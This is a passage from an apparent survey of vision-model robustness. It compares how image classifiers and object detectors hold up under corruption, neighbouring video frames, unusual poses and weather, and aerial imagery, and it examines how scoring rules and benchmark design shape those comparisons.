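| More parameters | Better within a family, especially with more training data | XCiT gains nothing from four times as many |
| Newer type of block | Better than older ResNets with a suitable recipe | ViT-B/16 falls behind ResNet-50 with a recipe that doesn't suit it |
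| More detector components | Little effect outside the backbone | Exchanging information between backbone layers may help |
| Higher clean accuracy | Better across many models | Cutting images into 16-pixel patches lowers one score and raises the other |

Some of the disagreement between these studies comes from differences in how they calculate scores. A ResNet-50 has an "mCE" of 57.9 in one paper and 76.7 in another, mostly because one appears to leave out the division by AlexNet's errors. Comparing DeiT-S from the first paper with ResNet-50 from the second gives a gap of 29 points, three times the gap that Bai and colleagues measured between the two models.

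Averaging over several test sets can also change a conclusion. Liu and colleagues cite ViT-L as a larger network that is no more robust than a smaller one, because it averages 35.4 against ViT-B's 35.8. Those averages cover ten test sets, three of which contain ordinary photographs. On ImageNet-C alone, ViT-L is ahead by 1.1 points. Tang and colleagues rank transformers above convolutional networks on adversarial attacks and below them on natural noise, so either could be called more robust, depending on the test.

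Retained performance, the measure Pathak and colleagues use throughout, also makes one weak detector look better than it is. FIBER-B, an open-vocabulary detector, scores 49.5 mAP on clean COCO pictures and 30.8 on pixelated ones, so it retains 62%. After fine-tuning on a different task, finding the object that a phrase describes, it scores only 15.5 on clean pictures and 10.9 on pixelated ones, but it retains 70%.

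## Classifiers and detectors compared

A classifier's accuracy on ImageNet-C and a detector's mAP on COCO-C are based on different pictures, labels and scoring methods, so comparing them gives little evidence of which model is more robust. A few studies have tested both kinds of model on the same or closely related pictures. Detectors' performance dropped less than classifiers' in some of these tests and much more in others, often depending on the scoring method.

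### Neighbouring video frames

A vision model may name an object correctly in one frame of a video and wrongly in the next. Shankar, Dave and colleagues, in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, measured how often this happens. They chose one frame from each of 3,139 videos, along with up to ten frames (about 0.3 seconds) on either side. Four people compared every neighbouring frame with the chosen one and discarded about 19% of them, mostly because the two looked different or the label was wrong.

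The test measures worst-case performance. A classifier gets credit for a video only if it classifies every neighbouring frame correctly. For a detector, the test replaces each chosen frame with the neighbour that gives the lowest average precision and then computes mAP.

The median accuracy of the classifiers fell by 16 points on frames from the video collection ImageNet-Vid and by 10 points on frames from another, YouTube-BB. Shankar and colleagues tested three detectors on ImageNet-Vid only, and the detectors' median mAP fell by 14 points. This drop is slightly smaller than the classifiers' drop on the same collection, but a point of mAP is not equivalent to a point of accuracy.

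| Model | Score | Chosen frame | Worst neighbour | Absolute drop | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | Accuracy | 67.5 | 52.5 | 15.0 | 78% |
| ResNet-50, also trained on the videos | Accuracy | 80.8 | 65.7 | 15.1 | 81% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 backbone | Accuracy of the most confident box's label | 77.6 | 65.4 | 12.3 | 84% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 backbone | mAP | 62.8 | 48.8 | 14.0 | 78% |
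| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 backbone | mAP, ignoring labels | 76.6 | 64.2 | 12.4 | 84% |
| CLIP | Accuracy | 95.3 | 89.2 | 6.1 | 94% |

The second and third rows are the fairest comparison because the classifier and the detector have the same backbone, were both trained on ImageNet and then on the same video collection, and each give one label per frame. The detector's accuracy drops about three points less, but it also starts about three points lower, so the two are almost equal on the worst frames. Each accuracy has a margin of error of nearly three points, so Shankar and colleagues do not treat the smaller drop as a real difference.

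The scoring rule alone can change whether a detector or a classifier ranks as more robust. Faster R-CNN retains 84% of its performance when scored by the label of its most confident box, compared with 81% for the classifier, but it retains 78% when scored by mAP.

Shankar and colleagues also scored the boxes without their labels, to see whether the detectors were finding the objects but misnaming them. They conclude that this did not improve the drop, but in their table the drop shrinks by 1.0 to 5.1 points for the three detectors, with at least 10.6 points remaining. Much of the loss therefore comes from the boxes themselves, even between frames that people see as nearly identical.

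CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, loses less than half as many points as either ResNet-50 classifier. The choice of classifier mattered more here than the choice between classification and detection. The reviewers removed frames with obvious motion or a change in blur, so these results cover small everyday movements, not fog or darkness.

### Unusual poses, surroundings and weather

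*OOD-CV* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2021) tested classifiers and detectors on real photographs of ten kinds of object, including buses, boats and chairs. Each test photograph differs from the training photographs in only one of five ways, which are the object's shape, pose, texture, surroundings and the weather. *OOD-CV-v2* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) added many more photographs and a sixth change, occlusion, made by pasting people, animals and plants over part of the object.

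The table gives accuracy for a ResNet-50 classifier and mAP for Faster R-CNN, with retained performance in brackets.

| Change | Classifier, 2021 | Detector, 2021 | Classifier, 2023 | Detector, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.2 | 72.6 | 83.9 | 40.6 |
| Shape | 73.2 (86%) | 61.6 (85%) | 68.7 (82%) | 34.9 (86%) |
| Pose | 73.8 (87%) | 62.4 (86%) | 76.1 (91%) | 30.4 (75%) |
| Texture | 76.2 (89%) | 56.3 (78%) | 67.6 (81%) | 34.6 (85%) |
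| Surroundings | 78.7 (92%) | 35.6 (49%) | 65.1 (78%) | 27.0 (67%) |
| Weather | 69.2 (81%) | 50.7 (70%) | 71.5 (85%) | 28.3 (70%) |
| Occlusion | – | – | 58.5 (70%) | 10.0 (25%) |

In the 2021 results, the detector retained less of its performance than the classifier under every change, though only barely less under changes in shape and pose. The gap was biggest for unusual surroundings, which lowered the detector's score by 37 points and the classifier's by 6.5. But the classifier had an easier task, because Zhao and colleagues cropped its pictures to the labelled boxes. The crops showed little of the surroundings, and the classifier never had to find the object.

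The 2023 results are more mixed. The detector retains more of its performance than the classifier when the shape or texture is unusual, and less under the other four changes. The classifier's loss from unusual surroundings has grown from 6.5 points to 18.8. The text of the 2023 paper still gives the detector's loss from unusual surroundings as 37 points, but the paper's table lists that loss as 13.6 points and the loss from occlusion as 30.6.

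Both versions use ResNet-50 and Faster R-CNN, so the reversals for shape and texture probably come from the new test photographs and the scoring. The 2021 paper counts a box as correct if its overlap is at least 0.5. The detector's score on ordinary photographs is much lower in 2023 (40.6, against 72.6 in 2021), which suggests that the later paper averages over stricter thresholds too.

Training can also change how classifiers and detectors compare. In the 2023 tests, adding photographs repainted in the style of artworks to the training data improved the detector under all six changes but made the classifier worse under five of them. Researchers who trained only their detectors on such pictures could easily mistake the effect of the training for an advantage of detection.

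Two changes at once hurt both classifiers and detectors more than multiplying their separate effects would predict. In the 2021 results, the classifier retains 87% of its accuracy when the pose is unusual and 81% in unusual weather. Applying both reductions to its original accuracy predicts about 60%, but it reaches 49.8% on photographs with both changes. For the detector, the same calculation predicts an mAP of about 44, but the actual figure is 29.8.

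### Aerial photographs

*A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (Mei, Lian and colleagues, 2023) tested 23 classifiers and 20 detectors on aerial photographs. Both groups were tested with the same seven corruptions, including simulated rain, snow and fog, each at five strengths. The results cannot show which group is more robust, because the groups had different tasks and different pictures. The classifiers sorted 10,000 pictures into 30 types of scene, such as airport or farmland. The detectors looked for vehicles, ships and other objects in a collection averaging 67 labelled objects per picture. Fog may hide most of the small objects in a picture but leave the scene recognisable as farmland.

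Scores on clean pictures were a better guide to rankings in bad weather for the detectors than for the classifiers. The five best detectors on clean pictures were also the five best in snow, in the same order, with YOLOv5 first. ResNet-152 was the best classifier on clean pictures but wasn't in the top five in fog, rain or snow, where the transformer Swin-T came first.

*REOBench*, the 2025 benchmark of aerial photographs, comes closer to a fair comparison because it uses the same pre-trained backbones for both tasks. It adds a single layer for classification, and Oriented R-CNN, a two-stage detector that can draw tilted boxes, for detection. The table gives scores on clean pictures and the average over 12 corruptions, with retained performance in brackets. The first four backbones learned by reconstructing hidden parts of pictures, and the last two learned from captioned pictures.

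| Backbone | Classifier accuracy | Detector mAP |
|---|---|---|
| SatMAE | 72.1 → 59.9 (83%) | 62.3 → 56.8 (91%) |
| Scale-MAE | 75.8 → 50.3 (66%) | 70.2 → 63.2 (90%) |
| RVSA | 84.6 → 55.3 (65%) | 71.0 → 62.5 (88%) |
| SatMAE++ | 91.4 → 67.5 (74%) | 65.2 → 59.5 (91%) |
| RemoteCLIP, ViT-B | 96.9 → 89.0 (92%) | 60.4 → 54.9 (91%) |
| RemoteCLIP, ViT-L | 95.5 → 90.3 (95%) | 70.2 → 64.0 (91%) |

The detectors retain about 90% of their score with every backbone, while the classifiers retain between 65% and 95%. The detectors are clearly more robust with the reconstruction backbones, but the classifiers retain slightly more of their score with the caption backbones.

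*REOBench* suggests that reconstruction makes a backbone sensitive to fine detail, which corruption destroys. That may explain why some classifiers do badly, but not why detectors built on the same backbones do well. The detectors may do well because they combine features from four depths of the backbone, whereas the classifiers use only its final output. The two tasks also use different photographs and labels, so the advantage may not come from detection itself.

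The ranking also changes with the type of corruption. The next table shows the retained performance of a classifier and a detector that both use GeoRSCLIP ViT-L, another caption backbone.

| Change | Classifier | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 99% | 95% |
| Haze | 99% | 95% |
| Gaussian blur | 99% | 91% |
| Motion blur | 73% | 89% |
| Rotation | 100% | 90% |
| Shift | 98% | 98% |
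| Scale | 79% | 82% |

The classifier performs almost as well on rotated images, probably because an airport seen from above looks much the same at any angle. It generally does well under other changes too, except motion blur and changes of scale. The two photograph collections may differ in resolution, in which case the same blur would not degrade both equally.

*REOBench* concludes that larger backbones make classifiers more robust and detectors less so. The conclusion about detectors depends on measuring robustness by the absolute drop in score. With RemoteCLIP, the larger backbone increases the detector's drop from 5.5 to 6.2 points, but it also raises the clean score from 60.4 to 70.2, so the detector keeps 91% of its clean score with either backbone.

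### The failure criterion

Detectors have done better than classifiers in some tests. One possible reason is a lenient rule for what counts as a failure. Under the simplest rule in Baidu's Perceptron code, a detector fails only when it no longer finds any object of the chosen class.

Suppose a picture shows three dogs, and dim light makes a detector miss each one with a probability of 0.4, independently of the others. The probability that it misses all three is

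0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064

so it fails on 6.4% of such pictures. A model that has only one dog to find, and misses it with the same probability, fails on 40%. If the rule were instead that the detector must find every dog, it would fail on 78.4% of the pictures with three dogs (1 − 0.6³).

| Dogs in the picture | Fails if it finds none | Fails if it misses any |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 64% |
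| 3 | 6.4% | 78.4% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 99.4% |

The detector's ability to recognise a dog is the same in every row.

Real misses are correlated, because darkness or fog usually affects all the dogs in a picture. Suppose the detector has a 0.1 chance of missing each dog in half the pictures, which are fairly bright, and a 0.7 chance in the other half, which are very dark. The average chance of missing a dog is still 0.4, but the detector now misses all three dogs in 17.2% of pictures, the average of 0.1³ and 0.7³. If it always found either all the dogs or none, it would fail on 40% of pictures and the advantage would disappear.

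The rule has the same effect in a search for the minimal perturbation. If the detector loses one dog when the picture is 50% darker, another at 65% and the last at 90%, the search records 90%. Zhong, Hu and Chen tested both classifiers and detectors, and a rule like this one would have favoured the detectors.

Mean average precision can reverse the advantage, because it depends on every object in a picture. If the detector finds 180 of the 300 dogs in 100 pictures with three dogs each, its recall is 0.6. If it also outputs no false boxes, its average precision is 0.6, the same as the accuracy of a classifier that fails on 40% of pictures.

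Suppose the dim light also produces 60 false boxes, spread evenly through the confidence ranking. Precision is then about 180 ÷ 240 = 0.75, and average precision falls to about 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. If the correct boxes are also slightly misplaced, with an IoU of 0.72, they pass only five of the ten COCO thresholds, and the mAP, averaged over all ten, is about 0.23. The same detector would pass on 94% of the pictures under the lenient rule.

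The video results are consistent with this explanation, since the detector had no clear advantage once Shankar and colleagues scored it the same way as the classifier. But the explanation can't account for the results in *REOBench*, where several detectors retained far more of their performance than the matching classifiers did, even though the detectors were scored by mAP.

### Several objects and false boxes

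Several objects in one picture can help a detector in other ways too. If its answer is the label of its most confident box, three dogs give it three chances to produce a confident "dog" box. A classifier may also benefit, because it combines features from the whole picture, and three dogs provide more evidence than one.

A classifier can be marked wrong for naming an object that is in the picture, such as a chair in a picture labelled "dog". Shankar and colleagues avoided this problem by accepting any of the correct labels when a frame had several. Researchers could measure the effect of extra objects directly by reporting results separately for pictures with one object and pictures with several.

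The lenient rule also ignores false boxes, so a detector can pass by guessing. Imagine that heavy corruption leaves a detector with 20 boxes, each labelled at random from COCO's 80 classes. The chance that at least one says "dog" is

1 − (79/80)²⁰ = 22%

whereas a classifier that guesses one of the 80 classes at random is right 1.25% of the time. A low confidence cut-off makes such lucky passes more likely, because the detector outputs more boxes.

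How much this matters depends on the perturbation. In simulated smoke, dust and darkness, Vinaykumar and Kamasani found that detectors mostly missed people, so there were few false boxes to raise their scores. Noise may be different, since RT-DETR detected smoke in noisy pictures that contained no smoke. mAP penalises false boxes only if they rank above correct ones, so it limits the benefit of guessing but doesn't remove it.

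### Coarser labels

COCO has one label for all dogs, while ImageNet has separate labels for more than 100 breeds. If blur makes a classifier confuse one breed of husky with another, its answer is wrong on ImageNet, but a detector trained on COCO that confused the same breeds would still output "dog". Suppose a classifier mislabels 40% of blurred dog pictures, and in three quarters of those errors it names another breed. If any breed counted as correct, it would be wrong on only 10% of the pictures.

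Pei and colleagues found some support for this explanation in their search tests. Accepting a classifier's second choice greatly reduced the number of failures, and many of the first and second choices were probably closely related classes.

However, broad labels did not make classifiers robust in the video test. Shankar and colleagues grouped ImageNet's narrow classes into the broader ones that the video collections use, and an ordinary ResNet-50 still lost 15 points between neighbouring frames. In both versions of OOD-CV, the classifier and the detector used the same ten broad classes, and the detector retained less of its performance than the classifier under most changes.

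Pathak and colleagues provide indirect evidence about detectors. The COCO and LVIS datasets label the same photographs, but LVIS has many more classes. Fine-tuning open-vocabulary detectors on either dataset affected their robustness similarly, which suggests that the labels mattered much less than the photographs. The relation between a detector's size and its robustness was also almost as strong on LVIS as on COCO. Neither result is a test of a classifier that must choose a single breed. Anyone with a classifier's saved answers could easily run that test by scoring them once by breed and once as "dog".

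### Attention to one region

Detectors may also have an advantage because they label objects one region at a time. A classifier gives one answer for the whole picture, so a cluttered background or another object can cause an error. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (Borji, 2021) provides the best evidence that isolating the object helps.

Borji reanalysed ObjectNet, a collection of 50,000 photographs that paid volunteers took of everyday objects from unusual angles and in unusual places. Its makers had reported that ImageNet classifiers were 40 to 45 points less accurate on it than on ImageNet. Many of the photographs show several objects, but the correct label names only one. Borji therefore drew a box around the labelled object in 18,574 photographs, covering the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, and ran six classifiers on the contents of the boxes.

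Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than the published figures for whole pictures, and 20 to 30 points higher than the figures Borji got by running his own code on whole pictures. The second comparison is fairer because the processing was the same. One classifier's accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%. Borji estimates that accuracy on ObjectNet would still be at least 15 points lower than on ImageNet.

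Borji also applied 14 of the ImageNet-C corruptions, at three severities, to 1,130 of the photographs. The three classifiers he tested were more accurate on the boxes than on whole pictures under every corruption. He calls this greater robustness, but the classifiers were also more accurate on clean boxes, so this result doesn't show that they lost a smaller share of their accuracy.

Cropping a picture to a box removes most of the background and many of the other objects. It also makes the labelled object larger, because the classifier receives every picture at 224 by 224 pixels. A smaller experiment helps to separate these effects. Borji trained three copies of ResNet-18 on pictures of ten COCO classes, one on whole pictures, one on cropped boxes, and one on only the object against a dark background.

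| What the classifier saw | Accuracy on clean test pictures |
|---|---|
| Whole picture | 66.9% |
| Box around the object | 78.0% |
| Object on a dark background | 80.3% |

Most of the gain came from cropping. On average the boxes covered about a third of the picture, so cropping made the objects roughly 1.7 times as wide and tall. Removing the rest of the background added only 2.3 percentage points, or seven of the 300 test pictures. For clean pictures at least, enlarging the object and removing other objects may matter more than removing the background. The copy trained on isolated objects was also the most accurate on corrupted pictures and the most robust to rotation, shifts and changes of scale.

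The main limit of Borji's evidence is that the boxes were drawn by a person who knew which object to look for. A detector has to find the object in the corrupted picture by itself, and its boxes may be wrong or missing. Shankar and colleagues found that the score for boxes alone fell by more than 10 points between almost identical frames. A better test of the region explanation would run a detector on the corrupted pictures and give the classifier whatever boxes it finds. Borji did not test detectors on ObjectNet but expects their performance to drop significantly.

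Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024) provide more direct support in *ObjectCompose*. They kept the object in each photograph and used an image generator to replace everything around it. Detectors were more robust to the new backgrounds than classifiers were. But they tested the classifiers on ImageNet pictures and the detectors on COCO pictures. They also started with ImageNet pictures that a group of classifiers mostly labelled correctly, so the classifiers' scores started high and had a lot of room to fall.

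The first OOD-CV results suggest the opposite, because unusual surroundings halved the detector's score. Zhao and colleagues conclude that detectors rely strongly on context. This is plausible even for a detector that labels one region at a time, because each layer of a backbone combines information from a wider area than the last, so the features inside a box also reflect what lies outside it. Labelling by region probably helps in cluttered pictures, but the background still affects the detector.

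### Larger pictures and training at several sizes

Detectors usually receive larger pictures than classifiers. In the 2023 OOD-CV tests, Zhao and colleagues gave the classifiers crops of 224 by 224 pixels and the detectors whole pictures whose shorter side was 800 pixels. They trained the detectors at 11 scales, with the shorter side resized to between 480 and 800 pixels.

A blur of a fixed width in pixels is milder on a larger picture. The strongest defocus blur in the adapted ImageNet-C code, 20 pixels wide, covers about 9% of the width of a 224-pixel picture but only 3% of the width of a 640-pixel one, a common size in COCO. If a program adds the blur before enlarging the picture, the blur grows too, and the detector has no advantage.

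The size of the object also matters. A dog that fills half the width of a classifier's 224-pixel picture is 112 pixels wide, so a 20-pixel blur covers 18% of it. A dog that fills a tenth of the width of a detector's 640-pixel picture is only 64 pixels wide. Although the picture is larger, the same blur covers 31% of the dog, which makes it harder to recognize.

The evidence that larger input images explain detectors' better results is weak. Tang and colleagues found that larger images had no clear effect on classifiers' robustness to natural noise. In the 2023 OOD-CV tests, the detector retained 70% of its score in unusual weather and the classifier 85%, even though the detector used larger images. Training at several scales should help most when objects appear at unfamiliar sizes, but Zhao and colleagues used it for all their detectors, so their results don't isolate its effect.

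### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would use the same backbone, training images, label set, test images and failure criterion for both tasks. The table shows how far the main studies meet these conditions.

| Study | Backbone | Training images | Label set | Test images | Failure criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shankar and colleagues, using the most confident box | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |
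| OOD-CV, both versions | Same | Mostly the same | Same | Mostly the same, but cropped for classifiers | Different |
| Mei and colleagues | Mostly different | Different | Different | Different | Different |
| *REOBench* | Same | Different | Different | Different | Different |

The backbone has to be the same because it can have a large effect of its own. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024), for instance, compared detectors with different backbones on COCO-C. Detectors with VMamba-T, a recent backbone that is neither convolutional nor a transformer, did better under most corruptions than detectors with the larger transformer Swin-S.

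Shankar and colleagues came closest to a fair comparison and found no clear difference in robustness between classification and detection. But they compared only one classifier with one detector, using 1,109 sets of frames with only small movements. Halving the margin of error would take about four times as many sets.

Researchers could extend the comparison to light, blur and weather by training each backbone twice on the same COCO photographs, once with a list of the classes in each photograph and once with boxes as well. Both versions should be trained on photographs of the same size, with the same random alterations. For the test, a program should resize each photograph, corrupt it and save it, so that both versions receive identical files.

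When a picture contains one object, researchers can score the classifier on its top label and the detector on the label of its most confident box. For pictures with several objects, each model can give a confidence that a class is present, which for the detector is the highest confidence among its boxes of that class. Researchers can then rank the pictures by confidence and compute average precision for both models in the same way. A picture with three dogs counts once, however many of them the detector finds, and the score doesn't depend on where the boxes are. The detector's ordinary mAP would still be worth reporting separately, because many users need accurate boxes.

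The same set-up could test the explanations one at a time. Researchers could compare pictures of one dog with pictures of three, narrow labels with broad ones, whole pictures with crops, and training at one size with training at several. They should report both the absolute drop in performance and the share of performance retained.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to meet all five conditions. Pathak and colleagues (2026) compare many backbones, but only in detectors. *REOBench* (2025) already has matching backbones and corruptions, and it could meet the other conditions fairly easily. Its detection photographs come with labelled boxes, whose classes could serve as a list of labels for each photograph. A classifier could then be trained and tested on the same photographs as the detector.
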